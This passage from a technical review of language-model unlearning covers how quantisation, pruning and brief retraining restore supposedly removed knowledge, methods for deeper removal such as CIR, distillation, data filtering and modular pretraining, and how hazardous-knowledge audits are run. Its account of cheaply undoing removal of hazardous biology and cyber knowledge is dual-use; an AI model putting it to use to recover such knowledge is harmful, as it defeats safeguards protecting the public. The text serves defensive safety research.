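where $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the block and $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring permitted values. If the largest weight is 200, the gap is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8. Suppose unlearning has changed a weight from 30 to 28. With 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change vanishes. With 8 bits they become 29.7 and 28.1, so most of it survives. Unlearning usually changes weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, and 4-bit rounding can erase many of these changes.

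The experiments used MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. The scores in the table measure knowledge of the forgotten texts by word overlap with the right answers. The reference model was fine-tuned without those texts. Both unlearning methods included ordinary training on the retain set.

| Model | News, full precision | News, 4-bit | Books, full precision | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
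| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Reference | 33.1 | 36.0 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 28.9 | 50.1 | 2.9 | 33.7 |
| NPO | 46.1 | 51.4 | 13.4 | 31.9 |

The comparison with the reference model makes the result convincing. Rounding changed the reference model's score only slightly, and in different directions for the two sets, so rounding doesn't create knowledge of the texts. But it moved the model unlearned with gradient ascent from below the reference to well above it. On a scale where the 4-bit reference is 0% and the 4-bit original is 100%, that model recovered to 77% for the news and 76% for the books. The model unlearned with NPO recovered to 84% and 61%.

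Zhang and colleagues report that, with unlearning methods that try to protect other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. These figures appear to be raw ratios, not shares of the lost knowledge that was recovered. Two other, more sophisticated 4-bit techniques gave similar results, while 8-bit quantisation had little effect. The experimenters had added this knowledge by fine-tuning, so the results also show that unlearning doesn't always delete fine-tuned facts.

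Later studies agree that compression can reverse unlearning but not on when. An informal follow-up from 2026 quantised unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned TOFU's invented authors. With 4 bits, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.03 to 0.67 after Gradient Difference and from 0.07 to 0.65 after RMU, compared with 0.10 for a reference model. After SimNPO, which had changed the weights more, it reached only 0.21. The experimenter also tried pruning, another form of compression. Setting the smallest 30% of weights to zero raised the probability to about 0.94 for all three. (The write-up gives the number of invented authors as 450 instead of 200, so its figures need confirming.)

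Khan and Sohel (2026) report a narrower effect in *DurableUn*. They unlearned by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, on top of a model already stored in 4 bits, then simulated rounding the adapter. After unlearning by gradient ascent, this rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8% to 26.2%. But the effect disappeared when they merged the adapter into the model and quantised the result in a standard 4-bit format. The informal follow-up used the same format and found large recoveries, so the outcome may depend on how the unlearning changed the weights.

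Khan and Sohel's 8-bit simulation probably broke the models. After rounding, accuracy on the questions the models were meant to forget was zero for every method, and Khan and Sohel also call 8-bit rounding harmless on that basis. But several of the models had forgotten nothing and answered about 60% of those questions correctly before rounding, so a harmless change would have left them at about 60%.

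Some unlearning methods are more resistant to quantisation. *KUDA* (2026) reports that the forgetting its method produces largely survives 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation, and Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, propose another way to protect it. Auditors should still test the compressed versions that people will run. If knowledge returns after quantisation, that is good evidence that the model still stored it, because rounding a model's weights can't teach it the contents of a news article.

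### What fast relearning proves

According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, adversarial studies have repeatedly restored much of what models had supposedly unlearned, with little further training. Such fast recovery may mean that the knowledge was there all along, since learning a subject from scratch should take longer. But it isn't conclusive, because a model that has kept its chemistry and general medicine may relearn biology quickly even if its knowledge of biology was deleted. The training may also reteach the answers, so Feng and colleagues recommend adding as little new information as possible. Deeb and Roger add that a count of training steps means little without a baseline.

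*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) provides such a baseline for knowledge from pretraining. The researchers trained small models, with 254 million weights, from scratch on Wikipedia. They trained one on all the articles and then applied RMU to remove its knowledge of biology. They trained another without the biology articles, and a third without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then trained all three on a mixture of biology and other text until each could predict biology text as well as an ordinary model.

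The RMU model needed 50 training steps. The model that had missed only biology needed 325, and the one that had also missed the neighbouring subjects needed 350. Related knowledge therefore reduced the training needed by a small amount at most, while having once learned biology reduced it by most of the total. Related knowledge could have a different effect in a large model, which has more general skill, but here it can't explain why the RMU model was so fast.

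Relearning faster than a reference model shows that something from the original training is left, but not that the model kept particular facts. Training on biology also gives a model ways of representing proteins, cells and species, and these would help it relearn even if every specific fact were gone. In the beekeeping example, a model that still had a clear representation of the mite might learn a new treatment date faster than one that had never been trained on text about it. To find out whether the facts remain, the auditor needs the split-facts test, because even a very good representation of the mite can't supply the year an unseen study appeared.

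A model may relearn more slowly than a reference model, as in the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier, because it is resistant to learning rather than because it lacks the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) produced such resistance deliberately. It filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to train the model to resist learning medicine. The resulting models learned medicine much more slowly than models trained only on the filtered data.

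### When nothing comes back

If further training recovers the knowledge under the right controls, the knowledge was in the weights. A failed recovery may only mean that the auditor used the wrong training. Deeb and Roger's test could miss facts hidden in many separate places in the model. An auditor could also easily stop too early, as the search for training settings that worked against RepNoise shows.

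A model may also fail to regain the knowledge because unlearning damaged it too badly. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retraining after RMU raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's accuracy on hazardous questions by 27 points. Other unlearned versions gained little because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour, but they would look robust in a table of recovery scores. In the quantisation experiments, the model unlearned with plain gradient ascent looked robust for the same reason. It scored zero on the forgotten texts at every precision, but it also scored zero on the texts it was meant to remember.

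An auditor can also control for differences in starting accuracy, which complicate comparisons between methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* does this by saving each model repeatedly during unlearning, retraining every saved version, and comparing versions that started with nearly the same accuracy on the questions targeted for unlearning.

A failed recovery is stronger evidence of deletion when the same training succeeds on a similar model and the model that resists it still works. Song and colleagues come close to this comparison with two models unlearned by Gradient Difference, which they chose using a separate measure of unlearning depth based on swapping hidden states between models. Retraining revived 80% of the answers in the shallowly unlearned model but only 2.5% in the deeply unlearned one, which scored higher on general usefulness (0.56 against 0.44). It revived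 none in a deeply unlearned RMU model, but without a usefulness score for that model, damage remains a possible explanation. The deeply unlearned Gradient Difference model is a plausible case of deletion, though the knowledge tested was about fictional authors and had been learned by fine-tuning.

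## Methods that aim at deeper removal

If a model regains its forgotten knowledge when it is retrained, its developer can try a more selective unlearning method, train a new model on the unlearned model's outputs, or start again and keep the knowledge out of the original model. Each option takes more computing than the one before, from a few seconds per fact for the first to a complete training run for the last.

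### More selective unlearning

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) argues that unlearning fails because it damages knowledge that many facts share. Training can make "Paris" a less likely end to "The capital of France is" by weakening the model's general concept of a capital. Sondej and Yang measured that an update meant for this fact weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Later training on other capitals repairs the concept and makes "Paris" likely again, which they think is why retraining on some forgotten facts restores others.

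Their method, CIR, tries to avoid the damage in the first place. To change a layer's weights, training multiplies two vectors: the activations coming into the layer, and a gradient that gives the direction in which the layer's output should move. CIR first removes from both vectors whatever is common across the forget texts. For an activation vector $a$, it computes

$$a' = a - (a \cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

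where $m$ is the average activation, scaled to length 1, and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the principal components, the directions in which activations vary most from text to text. Sondej and Yang remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. In the beekeeping example, the signals for "this is about bees" and "a season comes next" should drop out, leaving mostly what is particular to the midwinter treatment. The update then changes the MLPs so that their output on forget texts no longer points the way it did in the original model.

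Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped unlearning once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, then ran the split-facts test, retraining on 80% of the facts and asking about the rest. At that limit, none of the competing methods lowered accuracy by more than one point, so Sondej and Yang let those methods do 30 times as much general damage. The strongest competitor was Circuit Breakers, which turns the hidden states for forget texts away from their original directions. After retraining, the drop in accuracy from CIR was still 80 times as large as the drop from Circuit Breakers in biology and 30 times as large in cybersecurity. CIR takes less than three seconds per fact on a graphics processor.

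The ratio of 80 is high mostly because Circuit Breakers barely lowered biology accuracy. The largest possible fall, from a perfect score to chance, is 75 points, so Circuit Breakers must have lowered accuracy by less than one point. A simpler version of CIR, without training on the retain set, still ended at 51% accuracy in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, well above chance. The full version did better. Some of the remaining accuracy may be guesswork, since the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions where retraining helped, compared with 14% of the others.

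A more serious problem is that CIR may be unusually good at passing this test. It strips out what the facts have in common before it changes anything, so it could plausibly leave a separate block on each fact, which Deeb and Roger warned their test would miss. The low scores are therefore consistent with both deletion and fact-by-fact suppression. Compressing the model or asking for the same facts by description would be a useful further check. The experiment also covered only a few hundred facts, far fewer than a whole hazardous subject contains.

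Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, explain the recovery differently. They estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's value and the fraction measures how the answer's probability changes as that value rises. A positive $A$ means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means it works against it. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. With most of the common methods, Yang and colleagues found that the negative contributions grew much more than the positive ones shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". The finding agrees with Shone and Dunlap's evidence that some methods let an answer form and then suppress it.

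Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to Gradient Difference for changing the contribution of any neuron that works against the answer, so the model has to lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening the neurons that support it. They tested it on facts about celebrities that the models had learned in pretraining. After unlearning, they retrained each model on 10% or 30% of the forget set, or on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. The table gives accuracy on forgotten questions that weren't in the retraining data, which was 0% before retraining.

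| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, instructions | Qwen2.5 3B, 10% | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

SSIUU did best in every column, and its improvement over Gradient Difference is large enough to suggest that the penalty helps. But its lead over NPO in Llama is small, and the percentages seem to be based on few questions (4.76%, the unrounded figure for Qwen, is one in 21). Even with SSIUU, nearly a third of the forgotten answers came back in Qwen after the heavier retraining.

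Training against an internal sign of suppression can move the suppression elsewhere, as happened when Song and colleagues trained models to lower their J-Access scores. SSIUU seems to have mostly avoided this, because it also did better when Yang and colleagues retrained the models. But neither experiment settles whether recovery happens because retraining repairs damaged shared knowledge, switches off spurious neurons, or does both.

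### Training a new model on the outputs

Even an unlearning method that produces exactly the right outputs can leave the knowledge in the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this with small models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean text and a reference model on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two models' outputs hardly differed. They did the same with a model that started from random weights.

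All three models now behaved alike and were poor at Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The result was similar when they made a model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Dolgova and colleagues had argued that models with identical outputs can respond differently to further training, and here the difference came from what one of the models had once known.

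The fresh model suggests a way to remove the knowledge, but developers rarely have a reference model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher. They trained a randomly initialised student to match the teacher's output probabilities on unlabelled text, a process called distillation. Blocking the teacher's output is useful here because the student learns from that output. If the teacher computes the varroa schedule internally but the result never affects its predicted words, the student has little to learn the schedule from.

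Students of models unlearned with Gradient Difference, RMU and MaxEnt (which makes a model's predictions on forget texts as uncertain as possible) all relearned the forgotten material more slowly than their teachers, some nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The improvement was smaller for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was already worse. The RMU teacher solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of the forgotten problems, while the MaxEnt teacher solved 80% and 1.3%.

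How well distillation removes knowledge depends on how thoroughly the teacher suppresses it. If a fact is missing from the teacher's answers to direct questions but appears in other kinds of text it generates, the student could still learn it. Many unlearned models behave differently when the format changes, so a developer should test the teacher in several formats before distilling it.

The main drawback is the cost of training a new model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

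$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model is kept. If $\alpha$ is 0, the student starts as the unlearned model. Larger values of $\alpha$ shrink the old weights and add more noise, so training takes longer but less of the hidden knowledge should remain. At its strongest setting, this method, called UNDO, produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60% to 80% as much computing as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

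That saves a lot of compute for a small model, but 60% of the compute needed to pretrain a large one is still enormous. Distillation is more attractive to a developer who already plans to distil a large model into one that is cheaper to run, since unlearning adds only a short step before it. Lee and colleagues also report greater resistance to relearning on WMDP, but the comparison with perfect filtering comes from the Korean and arithmetic experiments, where the forgotten material was easy to tell from the rest. That isn't true of hazardous biology.

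### Leaving the material out of the training data

A developer can also filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the knowledge. This amounts to releasing the reference model and, strictly speaking, isn't unlearning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 biology documents that accompany WMDP. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. They checked the rest for dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses) with a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

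The stronger of the two filters discarded every document the word list flagged, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents, without using the classifier. The weaker filter did the same for most of training, but in the final phase it used the classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Both left general abilities intact. On WMDP biology questions that don't show the answer options, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with Circuit Breakers, a suppression method, which would therefore have looked more effective on the usual letter-choice test.

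The order reversed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect of Circuit Breakers but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of biology text related to the removed material, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. One attack, which altered the hidden states in a way optimised to produce right answers, did raise the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on questions without options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models a trick for multiple-choice tests, which is plausible because this kind of attack can supply information as well as uncover it.

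Filtered models can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard without a particular scientific abstract and trivial with it, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. This weakens filtering as a safeguard, but it also suggests that the models lacked the facts and weren't just confused. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract. No model resisted further training combined with a supplied abstract.

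Filtering also can't help with a model that already exists, and a developer who wants to remove another subject later has to train again. It seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from another study that had filtered out toxic text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because a model can be rude without precise knowledge, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents.

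### Storing the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering depends on labeling documents correctly. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer can either discard a lot of useful biology or let some hazardous material through. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) is meant to be less sensitive to labeling mistakes.

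SGTM reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, for instance one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Text labelled as belonging to the subject can change only the reserved weights. SGTM switches off the reserved part during training on text that is clearly about something else, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Ambiguous text can change all the weights, as in ordinary training. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

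Some unwanted text will always end up among the ambiguous material, and ordinary training on it could spread the knowledge through the whole model. An effect called absorption limits this spread. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject also changes that part more than the rest of the model. In one experiment, a model with 64 million weights learned English and Spanish, with 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, left unlabelled. After the experimenters removed the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models.

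SGTM also gave a better trade-off than filtering when the training data was Wikipedia and the unwanted subject was biology. At the same level of general knowledge, the SGTM model knew less biology than either of the two filtered models that the same researchers had retrained alongside RMU. It needed 350 training steps to relearn the subject, as many as the more strictly filtered model and seven times as many as the RMU model. Reaching the same general ability took about 5% to 6% more computing. However, these models had at most 254 million weights, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions.

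Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small extra MLP for each subject alongside the main MLP in every layer. The output of a layer's MLPs is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the extra ones, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. During training on virology text, the virology module is on and always learns, while the shared weights learn from only some of the batches. A company could then switch the module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everybody else, or delete it before releasing the weights.

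Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They report a compute ratio, which compares a model's loss with an ordinary model's loss over the course of training. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a subject's text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. It doesn't mean that 60% of the specialised knowledge remains, because general language skill also helps a model predict virology papers.

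With complete labels, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering. GRAM needed one training run to produce five combinations of subjects, while filtering would have required five. When the experimenters labelled only half of the data, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM's results also stayed close to filtering's in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew.

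When the data was fully labelled, a simpler method that trains a model without the special subjects and then teaches each one to a separate adapter did about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together or labels were missing. Its resistance to relearning is less certain than the comparison with filtering suggests, because Roland and colleagues retrained on only about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect that more training would bring back some of the knowledge. They also don't know how well the modules would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. No module can cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one if the two are largely the same.

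### Does entanglement cause the damage?

These methods are all based on the assumption that unlearning does harm because the knowledge to remove is entangled with knowledge to keep. CIR filters the shared part out of each update, while SGTM and GRAM are designed to prevent the sharing. Their results support the assumption only indirectly, because each method also differs in other ways from the methods it is compared with.

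Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested it more directly. They used SGTM to control how entangled biology was with everything else, and left the reserved part in place. They trained six 254-million-weight models on the same Wikipedia articles, with SGTM active for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. By three measures, keeping SGTM active for longer moved the hidden states for biology further from those for other text. Wybitul and colleagues then applied the same three unlearning methods to all six models.

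The comparison used the same amount of forgetting for every model, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text. With RMU and weighted gradient ascent, which pushes hardest against words the model predicts confidently, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much of the knowledge they were meant to keep as the most entangled one did. With the third method, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values, the most entangled model lost about 1.3 times as much as the least entangled ones, and the standard errors overlapped.

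The experiment provides causal evidence because the researchers set the level of entanglement themselves. Earlier studies compared different data or different unlearning algorithms. A more entangled subject may also be harder to remove for other reasons, such as how often it appears in the training data, and comparing subjects can't separate these causes. Here the forget set, the retain set and the unlearning methods were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

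Entanglement may not fully explain the difference in damage, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, because a different training procedure can change other properties too. The obvious candidate is where the knowledge is stored, since SGTM was designed to concentrate a subject in a small part of the model. The models also formed two groups, with a jump between 40% and 60%, so the results don't show damage rising steadily with entanglement. For RMU, the reduction in damage was small in absolute terms, because RMU did very little damage to retained knowledge in any of the models.

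The experiment was about how much forgetting biology harms a model's other abilities, and it didn't test whether the forgotten biology would return. It gives developers a reason to separate subjects during pretraining even if they plan to unlearn later, but it doesn't show that unlearning deletes more knowledge from a model whose subjects are less entangled.

### Why filtering looked less durable in protein models

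Most of the evidence for filtering as a safeguard comes from language models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion about protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and several partners. These models read sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn by filling in hidden ones. Researchers use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and several developers have already left viral data out of training as a precaution.

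Maiwald and colleagues trained models of the widely used ESM-2 design, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, on either the full data or versions without various groups of viral proteins. The filtering selectively weakened predictions about viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations in these proteins rose by 0.196 with unfiltered data, but by only 0.071 with viral proteins removed. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The effect on viral proteins was uneven, with one family of viruses accounting for more than three quarters of the damage to the largest model's ability to fill in viral sequences.

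But further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 24 exaFLOPs ($24 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) and cost less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the right data.

The filtered models had never seen the sequences, so this recovery can't be a sign of hidden knowledge. A relearning test needs a reference model because even a model that lacks the knowledge completely can learn it with little training.

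Results from ordinary fine-tuning need a similar comparison, with an unfiltered model given the same training. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model to predict mutations in non-viral proteins only, its score on viral proteins rose enough to close 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved, so the gap between the two shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09. Most of the filtered model's gain therefore probably came from practice at the task.

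*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that fine-tuning can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some biological models. These findings seem to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who call their filtered language models highly resistant to tampering. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as resistant. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with methods that fail after a few hundred training steps, and they concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues judge filtering by the cost of an attack, and they estimate that a single training run of the kind used against the filtered language models would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data.

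The amounts of computing are similar too. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each training token, the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 13 exaFLOPs, compared with 14 to 24 for the largest protein model. O'Brien and colleagues describe the *Deep Ignorance* attack as the amount of training their models withstood, while Maiwald and colleagues describe it as roughly the amount needed for recovery. Either way, the protein models weren't obviously easier to retrain.

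Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences because most are public, but they warn that this may not hold for other kinds of model. For language models, data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

Recovery also took more compute in larger models, rising from less than 0.04 exaFLOPs for protein models with up to 35 million weights to at least 14 for those with 3 billion. The larger models needed more training tokens because filtering had left them further behind. Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer, since larger models learn faster. If this trend continues, filtering could become a substantial obstacle to recovery in much larger models, though the trend comes from one training run per model.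 Protein models are usually smaller than the leading language models, so they would benefit less.

Other explanations are conjecture. One is that the tests differ in difficulty. The protein models were further trained on removed sequences and then tested on similar ones, whereas the language models were trained on scientific text and then tested on exam questions, which require using the knowledge in a new form. Another explanation is that the same chemistry governs all proteins, so a model trained on non-viral proteins may already have learned most of what it needs. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* offers some support for this, because simple linear probes could extract dual-use information from what the models had already learned. But Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some virus families had little effect on the others, which suggests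 that their models depended on examples from each family and generalised poorly between them. Testing how well both kinds of model predict unseen text or sequences of the removed kind would show whether the form of the test explains the difference.

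## Auditing hazardous subjects

An auditor who recovers the varroa schedule from an unlearned model can publish both the schedule and the questions used to recover it. With a dangerous subject, the most informative questions may be too sensitive to publish, and a successful recovery test produces a model that has the dangerous knowledge again. Deciding what the model should have forgotten is also harder, because much of the same knowledge has legitimate uses.

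### What a WMDP score shows

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. They add that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps that a weapon requires. The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that never learned the subject, but it fails for an unlearned one, as the recovery after training on school maths showed.

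Models now commonly get high scores, which show that they know many facts close to the dangerous ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on the biology questions of 78.1% for CWM, the coding model it assesses, and between 83.2% and 86.4% for three other open models. Zephyr-7B, the main test case in 2024, scored 63.7%. Because so many models score near the top, the benchmark does little to distinguish dangerous models from the rest.

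Li and colleagues checked whether their proxy tracks more sensitive knowledge. While writing the benchmark, they withheld 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. They later tested Zephyr on these questions before and after RMU, and both times its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions. So the effect of unlearning wasn't confined to the milder material. But they tested only one small model and one method, and the withheld questions came from the same project in the same format. The result is also consistent with a block that responds to biology vocabulary, which would lower both scores equally.

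Harder tests come closer to what a person would have to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that uses two of them. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions from dozens of expert virologists about practical laboratory work, some with images. In BioLP-bench, the model has to find a mistake in a laboratory protocol. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that a leading model scored 43.8% on troubleshooting questions, while experts scored 22.1%, but warns that success on written tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. The gap between test results and real-world success is probably smaller in cybersecurity, where evaluators can have the model try to break into a practice network. But each private evaluation of this kind covers only a few routes to harm, as Li and colleagues point out, so a model's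 poor score on one is little reassurance about the routes that evaluation leaves out.

The harder tests show whether a model has lost skills as well as facts. They are less useful for measuring recovery, because a small model may fail them even before unlearning and so have no lost accuracy to recover. WMDP is better for this because most models score far above chance on it before unlearning.

An uplift trial measures how well people, rather than models, perform a task with different kinds of help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which its model, Beam, gave no advantage over a comparable open model. That comparison can inform a decision about releasing Beam, but it can't show what unlearning achieved. Showing that would require giving one group the model as it was before unlearning and another group the unlearned version.

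### Drawing the boundary

WMDP mostly excludes defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, from what it targets for unlearning. It does target knowledge of viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, despite their significant benefits for gene therapy. The paper argues that the general public would gain little from this information and might misuse it. A gene therapy laboratory that relies on the unlearned model would probably disagree with this choice, because it needs that knowledge for its work.

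The choice of training data can only partly separate hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge in the same field. Li and colleagues prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computer security texts, but found that RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because a retain set close to the forget set risks reteaching what the model should lose. The texts that could have protected introductory virology therefore interfered with forgetting. Barez and colleagues add that removal can create new risks, because a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws elsewhere.

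Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, test whether unlearning can remove the harmful uses of a concept and keep the rest. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples, covering 68 concepts such as encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. The harmful answers come from an existing dataset that GPT-3.5 produced. For each one, GPT-5 wrote a harmless question about the same concept and an answer of similar length. Kale and Harris trained models on both halves, then tried to make them forget the harmful half. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the replies for harm and for helpfulness, and the measure of success is

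$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness on harmless questions} - \text{harm on harmful questions}$$

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. UNDIAL trains a model on its own output probabilities after making the unwanted words less likely.

| Training | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
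| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU did best of the unlearning methods but reached only half the separation of the model that never saw the harmful answers. Gradient ascent removed the harm but also most of the helpfulness. RMU improved with model size in another family, from 0.26 in Qwen2.5 3B to 0.53 in Qwen2.5 32B, but Kale and Harris had no comparison model at 32B. The concept mattered more than the method. Chemical synthesis, the example closest to WMDP, was among the three worst-separated concepts for two of the four methods on Llama.

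The model in the last row is a weaker reference than its harm score of 0.05 suggests, because the chat model it started from already scored only 0.08, presumably by refusing. Its low score therefore doesn't show that it lacks harmful knowledge. The benchmark mainly measures how well unlearning undoes bad behavior that fine-tuning has just taught. Plain refusal training beat every unlearning method at this, although Kale and Harris note that it had extra training examples and that their tests can't show whether a capability is gone. They ran no relearning tests, and they left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism. A model might also tell the two halves apart by style, since different models wrote them.

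A model from which a hazardous fact had been deleted often couldn't get a perfect score on ConceptGuard. If vaccine work and misuse depend on the same fact, a model that uses it for vaccine work but withholds it from misuse must still have it. Its developer has only blocked access in some contexts. This may be the best outcome for a public chatbot, but a person with the weights could look for the block and remove it. An auditor who finds the fact with a probe should count that against a claim that the fact was deleted, but not against a claim that the model separates harmless uses from harmful ones. Current methods do poorly in either case. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cites ConceptGuard and two similar benchmarks as evidence that standard methods damage closely related harmless expertise.

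Li and colleagues suggest that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The company would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend. The original model would also still exist, so any claim that the hazardous knowledge was removed would apply only to the public version.

### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

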